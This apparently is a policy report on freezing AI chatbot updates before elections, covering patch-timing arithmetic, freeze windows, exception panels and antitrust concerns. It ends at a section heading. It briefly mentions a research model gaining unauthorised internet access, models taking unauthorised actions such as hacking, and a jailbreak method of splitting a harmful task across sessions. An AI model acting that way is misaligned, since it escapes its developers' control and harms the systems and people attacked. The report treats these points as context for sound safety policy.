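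From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It still released GPT-6.1 Sol in ChatGPT Work, Codex and its API on 29 September, during the pause, according to OpenAI (2026).

At about the same time, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The company apparently never released it to the public. Rojas names GPT-6 Astra as the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two weeks after the election, so people using GPT-6 Astra in October would have had no newer Astra to switch to until after the vote.

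For those users, the security delay happened to have much the same effect as a freeze on new models. If OpenAI had solved the security problem in October, its election plan would not have stopped it from releasing the model the day before the vote.

Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model on 30 November, nearly four weeks after the midterms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would also limit employees' use of the model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, without stronger safeguards, the model was more likely to help people misuse it or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

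The six-week delay gives Anthropic's researchers time to work until a review in January, when the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. An election freeze ends on its set date without such a review. It would also be harder to defend to the engineers whose work it held up, whereas Anthropic could justify this delay by pointing to a specific weakness in its classifiers.

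The six-week delay was longer than either Meta's final-week ad restriction or the interval between the GPT-6 switch and election day. Amodei called such delays costly, but Anthropic accepted the cost. The company would find it hard to argue that withholding one new model for two weeks before an election was commercially impossible. Freezing every change to Claude would be a much larger commitment, because it would also delay fixes to models already in use.

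Competition makes any voluntary delay harder. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not stand by while rivals overtook it, and that its pause was meant to encourage other leading companies to support a broader halt. A company that froze its products alone before an election would also risk being overtaken. But rivals know election dates years ahead and so share a deadline, whereas they are unlikely to discover the same safety problem in the same week.

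## What is lost when fixes are withheld

On 21 July 2024, within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, Grok's answers to some users of X stated that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states where it had not, including Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas. If it had passed, the Democrats could not have replaced Biden with Kamala Harris on the ballot there. These were deadlines for candidates, so the error would not have made a voter miss a registration date, but it suggested that Harris could not legally run.

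Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and a disclaimer asked them to check its answers, but screenshots of the false list spread to other platforms. In a letter to Elon Musk, published by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024), the chief election officials of five states wrote, without giving a count, that the list had reached millions of people. Steve Simon, the Minnesota official who organised the letter, had earlier spoken of millions of views, also without giving a count. That is a smaller claim, because one person can account for several views.

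Election officials contacted X through their national association. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *X’s AI chatbot ‘Grok’ spread misinformation about Minnesota’s ballots* (2024) reported on 25 July that a company representative had replied by pointing to the disclaimer and saying X planned to update the technology in August. X corrected the answer on 31 July, so the error stood for ten days, at least six of them after X knew about it.

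The officials also asked X to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, as ChatGPT already did. Fernando (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot* that by 26 August, X had added a line above Grok's election answers pointing to Vote.gov, a federal website. The change did not seem to affect Grok's ability to make misleading pictures of the candidates, which people were posting in large numbers.

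Even a factual correction can look partisan. Simon approached his counterparts in all the states on Grok's list, but only four joined him in signing, according to The Washington Post's *Secretaries of state urge Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024). Four of the five signatories were Democrats, and the fifth was a Republican appointed by a Democratic governor.

X had not declared a freeze, but waiting for a scheduled update had the same effect for a while. In July there was still time to correct the mistake. If the same error had appeared on 26 October and lasted as long, X would not have corrected it until election day.

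### Fixes that a freeze could block

A factual correction like Grok's is usually the least risky kind of fix, particularly if the developer only adds a link to an official source. Retraining the model to correct the fact is riskier.

New defences against jailbreaks are harder to judge. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, some attackers split a harmful task across several sessions so that no single session looks suspicious. Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns showed that a model can do far more harm without its safeguards. If somebody published a new jailbreak in late October, a strict freeze would leave it working until after the vote. But a hastily tightened filter might also refuse ordinary questions about voting.

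Some improvements come only with a new model. A developer can often add a separate safety classifier to an old model, but can't transfer behaviour the new model acquired in training. GPT-6's lower rate of working around restrictions, for example, reached users only along with all the model's other changes. Nearly every launch makes something safer or more accurate, so a developer that wanted to release a model during a freeze could nearly always describe the release as a fix.

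Security patches repair flaws that let intruders into a system. They usually don't change a chatbot's answers, so a freeze gains little by blocking them, and an unpatched flaw can do a lot of harm. An intruder who reached the system prompt could deliberately change a chatbot's answers, as an unauthorised edit changed Grok's in May 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a report from a company that tracks attacks, counted 28 flaws in AI products that attackers had newly exploited. In attacks on LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, they stole login credentials, probably including some for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services.

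### How soon attackers use a disclosed flaw

The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. Exploitation began on average three days after a flaw became public, and within a week in 71% of cases, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 without a password or a mistake by a user. If a developer learned of such a flaw on the first day of a two-week freeze and waited until the end to patch it, attackers would probably exploit it first.

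VulnCheck's median for the first half of the year is much longer, at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. It is longer mainly because it includes old flaws that attackers had only just started using, and about one in nine of these had been public for more than four years. Attackers had exploited 23% of the 495 flaws on or before the day of publication.

Google's security researchers found an even shorter interval when they counted from the release of the patch to the start of attacks. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) put the latest estimate at −7 days, meaning attacks typically began a week before the patch was released. Attackers may therefore already be using such a flaw by the time a developer has a fix.

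Patches can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor repaired. Google's researchers think AI is making this easier. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they described a flaw in BeyondTrust software that one group of attackers exploited within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a working attack when he had only a rough idea of the flaw. A developer that announced it was holding back a particular security fix until after an election would give attackers a similar hint.

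Most flaws are less urgent. According to VulnCheck, the number of flaws that attackers newly exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to sort flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four within three days. When CISA examined one large agency, 1% of its flaws were that urgent and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If an AI developer's flaws were similar, it could postpone most of its security patches for two weeks with little added risk, as long as it released the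 urgent ones at once.

Many organisations are slow to patch even without a freeze. The rating agency Moody's found that known exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to fix (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). An AI developer should be able to fix its own chatbot much faster, because it runs the servers and doesn't have to wait for customers to install an update.

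### Weighing a fix against the fault it might add

A developer deciding whether to release a fix during a freeze has to compare two harms. Suppose the existing fault does r units of harm a day and T days remain in the freeze window. The fix has a probability p of introducing a serious new fault, which would do L units of harm before the developer could roll it back. Keeping the fix back costs rT, and releasing it costs pL on average, so the developer should release it if

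rT > pL.

In an invented example, r = 2, T = 14, p = 0.05 and L = 300, where one unit of harm might be a thousand people misled. The expected harm is 2 × 14 = 28 from waiting and 0.05 × 300 = 15 from releasing, so the developer should release the fix. With one day left, waiting would cause only 2 units of harm, so the developer should hold the fix until the window closes. The two harms are equal with seven and a half days left.

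A new fault might also do less damage with so little time left before the vote. If the 300 units came from 100 a day over three days, then on the last day the expected harm would be 2 units from holding the fix and 5 from releasing it, so holding would still be right.

A developer that waits will presumably release the same fix after the vote, with the same chance of a new fault, but the rule treats the harm from that later fault as negligible. If that harm would be L′, the right-hand side becomes p(L − L′). When L′ equals L, it is zero and the developer should release the fix immediately. Unless testing improves the fix in the meantime, waiting makes sense only if a new fault would do unusual harm during the event, as a wrong polling date would in the last days of a campaign.

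System administrators have long faced a similar choice. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) advises installing a patch as soon as the expected cost of a break-in exceeds the cost of installing the patch plus the expected cost of the patch being faulty. The risk of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the flaw, while the risk from the patch falls as other people install it and report problems.

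As evidence on p, they also checked how often software makers had to replace a security patch. One of them, Adam Shostack, later put the figure at about one patch in six, mostly within 30 days (Shostack, in *Microsoft and Security*). Not every replaced patch had done serious harm, so p would be lower. For readers who couldn't estimate the risk of a break-in, the paper suggested patching after ten or thirty days. LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* (2002) noted that a flaw already under attack would need a different calculation. At the speeds Rapid7 recorded in 2026, ten days would often be too long.

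Nobody has comparable figures for fixes to chatbots, so a developer would have to estimate p from its own releases. It has more control over L. Suppose it gives the fix to 10% of users two days before everyone else, and would notice four out of five serious faults in the fix in that time. A fault it noticed would do 30 units of harm instead of 300. The average harm from a serious fault falls to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 300 = 84, and pL drops from 15 to 4.2. The other 90% of users keep the old fault for two more days, which adds 3.6, so the total expected harm is 7.8. The developer should then release the fix if at least four days remain.

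That result depends on the trial catching the fault. If it caught only one serious fault in five, as might happen with a sycophantic update that people liked, the total would be 15.9, and the staged release would be slightly worse than giving the fix to everyone at once.

Haste weakens the case for releasing a fix. If engineers skipped some tests to get a fix out that afternoon, and p rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the average loss from releasing it would be 45. Waiting would be better even with fourteen days left. Difficult repairs often go wrong at first. *Talos* (2017), a paper on software security, found nine flaws that had taken developers between two and six attempts to patch correctly. CrowdStrike's 2024 outage began with a routine security update. But some checks delay a release without making it safer. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations measure how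 long their patches take to reach every machine, then identify which checks are critical and which are only bureaucratic habit.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Daily harm is rarely constant. If a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for the polls, few people act on the answer two weeks before the election, but many could on the day. Suppose the fault causes half a unit of harm on each day before the vote and 40 units on election day. With one day left, waiting would cause 40 units of harm and releasing the fix would cause 15, so the developer should release it, which reverses the earlier answer. In such cases, the sum of the harm expected on each remaining day should replace rT.

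The potential loss from a new fault (L) can also rise, because a fault that affected voting answers would do the most damage just before the election. This depends on whether the fix could plausibly disturb those answers. A link to the county's website probably couldn't, but new weights could.

The calculation also assumes that the harms are comparable. A stricter image filter might stop some fake pictures of ballot fraud and also refuse a teacher's request for a cartoon about voting. A developer may have no sensible way to express both in the same units. It can still rearrange the rule and hold the fix only if

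L/r > T/p.

With the original numbers, T/p is 14/0.05 = 280, so the developer has to judge whether the new fault would be worse than 280 days of the old one. That is often an easier question, but people from different parties could answer it differently if one fault hurt mainly one side.

The developer also makes all four estimates. A team that wants to launch its model can easily convince itself that the old version's faults are serious and the new version's risks are small. If the developer wrote down its estimates before the release, others could at least compare them later with what happened. Deciding in advance which kinds of fix are exempt from the freeze would leave less room for such reasoning under pressure.

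### What a delay can teach

Economists have studied the more general problem of deciding whether to do something irreversible before knowing how it will turn out. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If a government leaves a valley alone this year, it can still build there next year, but if it builds now and later learns that it was precious, it can't restore the valley. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value, called *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and people can learn something during the delay.

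The example with 14 days left shows how much it matters whether engineers learn anything during a delay. Suppose they could spend one day on a test that would reveal any serious new fault. Waiting that day would lose 2 units. There is also a 5% chance that the test would find a fault, in which case they would keep the old version for the other 13 days and lose another 26 units. That possibility adds 1.3 to the expected loss, for a total of 3.3. Releasing the fix immediately has an expected loss of 15, so testing first reduces the expected loss by 11.7. If the engineers waited a day without testing, they would lose 2 units and still face the same expected loss of 15.

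Ordinary companies can learn about a patch by waiting for others to install it. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) reports that system administrators look online for other people's experience of a patch before installing it. Nobody outside OpenAI can try a new version of ChatGPT first, so the company learns about an unreleased fix only by testing it. If engineers stop testing during a freeze, the company learns nothing more about the fix, and the delay has no quasi-option value (the value of waiting for more information).

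Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. A firm that can't resell a factory may do better to wait before building it, even if the factory looks profitable today. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how their idea relates to his and Arrow's. Dixit and Pindyck's value of waiting, unlike Arrow and Fisher's, can include a gain from the delay itself, even if nobody learns anything. An election freeze can bring that kind of gain, since a new fault matters less once people have voted.

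The comparison with wild land is also weaker because leaving a valley alone keeps both choices open, while leaving a fault in a chatbot can do permanent harm. X could correct Grok's answer on 31 July, but it could not recall the screenshots or find everyone who had believed them. A wrong polling date can make someone miss the vote whether it came from a new update or from an old fault that the developer had declined to fix. Irreversibility therefore doesn't by itself favour a freeze, but it is a reason to care about the size of both harms.

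### Rivals and downloadable models

Critics can also object that a freeze by one company achieves little while everyone else's systems keep changing. If Anthropic had frozen Claude for the last two weeks before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI would still have released GPT-6.1 Terra. Other developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download, retrain and run without asking the developer. People who want to deceive voters can choose whichever model suits them.

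A recent attack shows how capable the downloadable models have become. At the end of August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management servers through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents took less than four hours to get from an empty workspace to the first break-in, and they compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, reports that they ran on a cheap model with downloadable weights. Such attacks still seem unusual. Pogorelec notes that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked, and people still chose the targets.

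The objection is less persuasive if the freeze is meant to prevent a developer's own mistakes. If an update causes ChatGPT to give wrong voting information, people who rely on it are misled whether or not Claude or a downloaded model is also wrong. OpenAI can avoid introducing such an error that week by freezing its own product, even though it can't control its rivals' updates. The benefit grows with the number of users, so a freeze by one of the largest developers could be worthwhile even if no other company joined in.

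This reply doesn't work for deliberate misuse. Attackers keep looking for new jailbreaks during a freeze, and they can study a frozen filter knowing it won't change until a published date. Competition from other models is therefore a stronger argument against freezing defences than against freezing weights. A developer could keep its model fixed and still update the classifiers that guard it.

New downloadable models appear all the time, but a copy on somebody's own computer stays the same until the owner replaces it. If that copy gives the wrong date for an election, the original developer cannot correct it.

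## How a developer could set a freeze window

A developer that decided to freeze before elections would first have to choose which elections. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have users in most countries, so the simplest rule would be to stop changing the product everywhere whenever any country votes. That rule would leave almost no time for releases. James, Garnett and Caal-Lam (2025), in *Billions voted in 2024, but Electoral Integrity Project exposes cracks*, put the number of national elections in 2024 at 74, in 62 countries. Suppose each of n elections has a freeze window of w days and the windows fall at random in the year. A given day escapes one window with probability 1 − w/365, so the expected share of the year under a freeze is

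1 − (1 − w/365)ⁿ.

With 74 elections, seven-day windows would cover 76% of the year and 14-day windows would cover 94%. The 14-day windows would leave the developer about 20 days a year to deploy, scattered in short gaps.

Freeze windows would cover most of the year even when there are fewer elections. Legit.ng's *Full List of 47 Elections Set to Hold from January to December* gives a lower count for 2026, but freezing for those 47 elections would still take up 60% of the year with seven-day windows and 84% with 14-day windows. Election counts can also understate the number of freezes needed. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks elections, counts a vote with a runoff as one election, but a developer would have to freeze for both rounds.

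Real elections cluster, so their freeze windows overlap. This lowers the total number of frozen days in a year but makes individual freezes longer. In autumn 2026, 14-day windows ending on the polling days in Sweden, Russia, Latvia, the Czech Republic (Senate), Brazil, the United States, New Zealand and Cape Verde would have merged into one freeze from 31 August to 15 November. That freeze would have blocked 11 of the 13 main releases that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made between 1 October and 20 November.

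### One country at a time

If the developer froze its product only in the country holding the election, each freeze would last 14 days, or about 4% of the year. With 74 elections a year, an average of about three countries would be under a freeze at any time.

A freeze is less demanding than making a special version of a model for an election period, because the version it needs already exists. Developers routinely keep old snapshots running next to new ones for API customers, and OpenAI limited a feature to one country when it switched on its polling-place information only for the United States. João Victor Archegas, a researcher at Brazil's Institute for Technology and Society, doubts that an AI company could easily make a special election version, according to Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, but he was discussing rules that require chatbots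 to answer differently.

Running two versions of a model still costs money, because the old one occupies servers that the new one could use and engineers have to patch both. Some parts of the system also serve every country. The routing change that sent Claude requests to the wrong servers in August 2025 would have reached users in a country under a freeze if they had shared those servers. A developer would need to hold back such changes everywhere or review them more carefully.

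Limiting a freeze by location is also imperfect. For a chatbot, the developer can use the country on a user's account, but this misses some citizens living abroad. People who use business customers' apps are harder to locate, because the developer may see only the server that sent the request. For these apps, the practical answer is to leave aliases and retirement dates unchanged during the window, or to let customers pin their apps to one snapshot well before it.

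Freezing by language would be worse than freezing by country. A freeze on Portuguese for Brazil's election would also cover Portugal, Angola and Mozambique, and a freeze on English for a US election would cover much of the world.

A developer could also freeze by topic, sending questions about the election to the old model and everything else to the new one. This is more tempting because few chats are about elections, as Velez and colleagues found, so nearly all could move to a better model. But a separate classifier would have to recognise the political questions, and it would miss some. People also move into politics from other subjects, so a conversation about a lost job could switch models halfway through. A topic freeze is a reasonable fallback for a company that can't run the old model for a whole country.

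Freezing only for a developer's largest markets would give a voter in Latvia less protection than one in the United States, even though an election in a small country can be just as close. Running an old model costs less where there are fewer users, so extending the freeze to Latvia would add little to that cost. The cost of writing test questions and finding reliable local officials falls much less. A fair compromise would be to apply the same freeze to every national election and spend more on local testing where there are more users.

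Applying one rule everywhere also means freezing for elections that are neither free nor fair. James and colleagues report that the Electoral Integrity Project ranked Syria, Rwanda, Chad, Iran and Belarus lowest for 2024. Including these countries' elections does little harm, and it means the company doesn't have to announce which governments' elections it considers real.

Other events need shorter or narrower freezes. A developer could hold back changes for a few hours around each of the Federal Reserve's eight yearly rate decisions. In an emergency, it could halt unfinished releases in the affected country.

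### How many days

Existing rules cover periods of very different lengths. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned posting AI-altered content on social media from 72 hours before the 2026 vote until 24 hours after it (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). Meta's block on new political ads lasts a week, and the US rule on voter rolls covers 90 days.

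A better guide is how long it takes to find and undo a bad change. OpenAI finished rolling back its April 2025 GPT-4o update about four days after the rollout ended. The two Claude episodes that Vasilyev recorded in September 2026 lasted five and six days, and X took ten days to correct Grok's false ballot deadlines. If a developer stopped making changes 14 days before a vote, a fault introduced on the last day of releases would end before the vote if it lasted no longer than these did. A subtle slant might last much longer, since nobody has yet explained the shifts of September 2024.

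Early voting is a reason for a longer window. Suppose that 40% of voters vote evenly over the 20 days before election day and the rest vote on the day. A four-day fault would overlap with 8% of the voting if it ended two weeks before election day, and with 66% if it ended on election day. Each extra day at the start of the window therefore protects far fewer voters than a day at the end, but holds back about as many fixes.

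The early days of a freeze are more useful than those figures suggest, because a chatbot's effect on opinions can last for weeks, as it did in Velez and colleagues' side experiment.

Longer windows also widen the gap between what the developer's staff can use and what the public can. The 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that Anthropic probably did more harm than good by withholding Claude Mythos from the public for four months while using it internally. A two-week freeze would add little to such a gap, but a 90-day freeze would add a lot.

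Fourteen days is therefore a defensible length for the strictest part of a freeze, though nobody has measured which length works best. The end date matters too, since Meta twice kept its ad restrictions in place past election night. A developer could plan to end its freeze 48 hours after the polls close and extend it a week at a time if the result is disputed, up to a published maximum of, say, four weeks.

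Runoffs can leave a short gap between freezes. Brazil voted on 4 and 25 October 2026. A developer that froze deployments for 14 days before each round and two days after it would have had five open days, from 7 to 11 October, to release all the updates it had held back. It would be safer to keep the freeze going for the whole 37 days, but that could delay releases substantially. OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to GPT-6 on 7 October, and Brazilians would have had to wait until the end of the month.

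### A hard stop or rising thresholds

A developer can ban all changes from a certain hour or make approval gradually harder to get. The US National Weather Service does both, and Meta's engineers vary how strict they are from event to event.

A hard stop is easier to explain, and staff can't negotiate exceptions. But it encourages teams to rush releases out on the last permitted day. Rising thresholds remove that deadline, but they depend on judgements that people under pressure to launch can skew. A hard stop suits new model weights, because no developer has enough past releases to score their risk. Filters and prompts change often, and some late changes to them protect voters, so a higher threshold suits them better.

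An earlier deadline would reduce the rush. A developer could require any new default model (the one people get without choosing) to reach all its users at least seven full days before the window opens. For the 2026 midterms, the deadline would have been 13 October. OpenAI could probably have met it with GPT-6, but GPT-6.1 Terra would have come too late to become anyone's default.

### Three classes of change

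The following division is an original proposal based on these precedents, not any company's policy.

| Class | Changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | New default models; retirements that move users to another model; new features that make realistic images, voices or video, or that make the chatbot more persuasive | One release can change answers on every subject, or give people a new way to deceive voters |
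| Allowed after extra review | Safety classifiers, system prompts, search and routing; new models that people have to select themselves | The change may protect voters, but a mistake could mislead or silence many of them |
| Always allowed | Rollback; security patches; corrections to voting dates, places and rules from an official source | Waiting is usually more dangerous than acting |

For extra review, a developer would compare the old and new systems' answers to a fixed set of election questions, release the change in stages, and get approval from someone outside the team that made it. Changes in the "always allowed" class would still need testing. Knight Capital made its losses worse with a rollback, so a developer should rehearse returning to the previous version before the window opens. Every change in the last two classes would go into the exception log.

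The hardest case is a new model that is safer overall but untested on election questions. If it is ready nine days before the vote, it should not become the default, even if it resists jailbreaks better and makes fewer factual errors than the current model. A model can improve on average and still get worse on one subject, as GPT-6's mixed safety results suggest. Testing it on election questions during the window would be useful, but the developer should keep the ban even if the results are good, because the GPT-4o update also did well in most of its tests. The developer could offer the model to people who pick it by name, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2.

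The answer would be different if the current model had a fault that was doing serious harm every day. The developer should first try a stricter classifier, switch off the affected feature or return to the previous model. If none of these worked and waiting was clearly expected to do more harm than releasing the new model, an emergency exception would be justified. Such exceptions should be rare enough for the company to announce each one publicly the same day.

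Some corrections belong in the middle class of changes. When Google's AI Mode failed to name the winner of the 2020 election, the fact was not in doubt, but the repair involved the system that checks election answers in general, so a mistake could have affected answers about other races. Replacing one wrong poll closing time with the county's own figure doesn't carry that risk. A correction's class therefore has to depend on how engineers make it as well as on what it corrects.

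Teams will also be tempted to label other changes as security patches to get them through the freeze. A simple safeguard is to ask the system the fixed set of questions before and after the patch. If the answers change by more than they normally do from day to day, the patch goes to review. If attackers are already using the flaw, the developer can release such a patch first and review it afterward.

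Courts can also force a change. Fernando Neisser, a Brazilian election lawyer, told Courthouse News that his country's electoral court can get content taken down in an hour or two, while an ordinary court might take a month. A freeze policy doesn't exempt a developer from such an order, so the developer would have to comply and log the change.

### Who should approve exceptions

Company staff know the system best and can act within minutes, but they also have the most to gain from an exception. In 2026 they had a stake in the election itself. Hashim and colleagues report that, days before the midterms, industry-backed groups and AI safety groups were arguing over how much AI mattered to voters. They also report that Representative Greg Casar had said Democrats would call AI chief executives before Congress if the party won the House. An executive who approved a late change to how a chatbot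 described the two parties would struggle to convince the losing side that the decision wasn't political.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett compare four ways to oversee a different kind of stop, in which developers pause work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same outside auditor, or obey a law. They consider voluntary pausing the easiest to start but the least reliable. A law would get the most compliance but take time to pass. They find the shared auditor particularly promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone and have less reason to be lenient, though they expect companies to hesitate to give one organisation so much power.

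That worry is smaller for an election freeze. Alaga and Schuett's auditor would have to judge whether a model was dangerous enough to stop work across the industry, and later whether it was safe to resume. An election freeze starts, and normally ends, on dates set in advance by the election calendar, so outsiders would only need to judge exceptions and extensions.

Election authorities have more legitimacy than a panel chosen by a company, and Brazil's electoral court has already written rules for chatbots. For the 2026 election, it barred AI systems from ranking or recommending candidates, even if a user asks, according to The Rio Times. But these rules cover what a chatbot may answer and don't stop a developer from changing the model. Neisser said that the court had agreements and regular contact with social media companies but not with OpenAI, and he didn't expect that to change before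 the vote.

The court's decisions can also be close. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that in September the court voted 4–3 not to punish Senator Flávio Bolsonaro over an AI-generated video of his father, the former president, shown at a party convention in July. The judges split even though they could all see the video, and they would probably find it harder to agree on whether a two-line edit to a system prompt favoured a candidate.

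More seriously, a government could use its power over a freeze to suppress corrections. If a chatbot gave the wrong polling hours for an opposition stronghold, officials loyal to the government could refuse to let the developer correct the error. Election authorities aren't always independent. James and colleagues note concerns about India's Election Commission after a 2023 law gave the executive significant influence over appointments to it.

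Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting AI models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. *Check Before Launch*, a proposal for mandatory safety reviews from the US think tank Third Way, warns that political decisions about releases could let more dangerous models through.

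These risks suggest dividing the work, and the division described here is again this report's own proposal. A published rule would set the freeze dates from the official election calendar. The election authority would supply facts about voting but could not veto a correction, a rollback or a security patch. A senior employee and a member of an outside panel would both have to approve any change that needs extra review. The panel might include retired election officials from rival parties and a security engineer, with one member always on call. It could refuse a change but not order one, so nobody could use it to insert a slant. If the on-call member didn't answer within two hours, the company could make an urgent protective change and justify it afterwards.

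### Freezing alongside rivals

Companies have been reluctant to promise to hold back alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous work in cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026). It announced a six-week delay that November, but partly to encourage others to follow.

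If all the large developers froze on the same day, none would fall behind. But rivals who agree on when to launch their products may be breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that much of the claim rests on public statements. Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of the other companies responded in agreement the same day. The subscribers argue that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less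 valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

Federal officials have shown little sympathy for the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned their sincerity in asking for more safety regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). By contrast, state lawmakers asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

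The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert doubted that agencies could legally weigh safety against lost competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected that defence. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

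A short election freeze should be easier to defend than a general slowdown, but the safest course is for developers to make no agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make independent commitments without discussing them with one another, or pass information through a third party. Election dates are public, so windows that companies choose independently will largely overlap. A company should avoid announcing that it will freeze only if its rivals do, since that could look like an invitation to make a deal. Companies also should not punish a rival that keeps releasing models. If they want a common start date or a shared panel, they should ask for a business review letter long before the campaign.

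### A sample schedule

Suppose a country elects its parliament on Sunday 14 May 2028, with polls closing at 8pm. The schedule below is an original example of how one developer could apply the rules above. The strict two weeks run from 1 May to polling day.

| Date | What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Three months remain | Publishes the freeze window, the three classes of change and the panel's members |
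| 23 April | Deadline for new default models | Completes its last rollout and rehearses a rollback |
| 30 April | Last day before the window | Ends trials of new versions; saves the system's answers to 3,000 election questions |
| 1 May | Freeze begins at midnight | Postpones model retirements; keeps the current model for users in this country |
| 4 May | A flood closes 12 polling stations | Adds the new addresses from the official database the same day |
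| 5 May | A safer new model is ready | Releases it elsewhere; keeps the old default here |
| 8 May | Somebody publishes a jailbreak for making fake ballot notices | Tests a stricter classifier, gets the panel's approval and gives it to 10% of users |
| 9 May | The classifier is refusing some ordinary questions about postal votes | Corrects it, repeats the test and starts again with 10% |
| 10 May | The corrected classifier works | Gives it to everyone in the country |
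| 11 May | Attackers begin exploiting a flaw in a login tool | Patches it within hours |
| 12 May | A team wants to shorten answers about the parties' tax plans | Refuses, because waiting does no serious harm |
| 14 May | Polls close at 8pm | Switches on live vote counts that it installed and tested in April |
| 16 May | Two parties are 900 votes apart and officials order a recount | Extends the freeze by a week, with the panel's agreement |
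| 23 May | The recount confirms the result | Ends the freeze at 8pm and starts releasing the delayed changes one at a time |

People have to be on duty for all of this. Six days before the 2026 midterms, Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* that OpenAI had a "war room" to monitor its products during the elections. It focused on stopping the models from acting harmfully on their own and users from breaking the company's rules. A freeze team would also need to put the saved questions to the system every day to check for unapproved changes. In this example, the team should start on 1 May, because people are already voting by post then.

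The safer model reaches this country's users at least 18 days after it was ready, and seven of those days are due to the recount. If it would have prevented many serious errors a day, that is a lot of harm to accept for a fortnight without model changes. The developer can reduce this harm by testing its next model on election questions before 23 April, so that a good model is already in place when the freeze window opens.

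## How outsiders could check that a freeze was kept

In the sample schedule, the developer's team asks the system the saved election questions every day to look for unapproved changes. Voters, candidates and journalists would have to trust the company's account of the results. If someone edited the system prompt on the last weekend before the election and left the edit out of the exception log, the company would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Even an honest company couldn't prove that nothing had changed.

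### What developers disclose now

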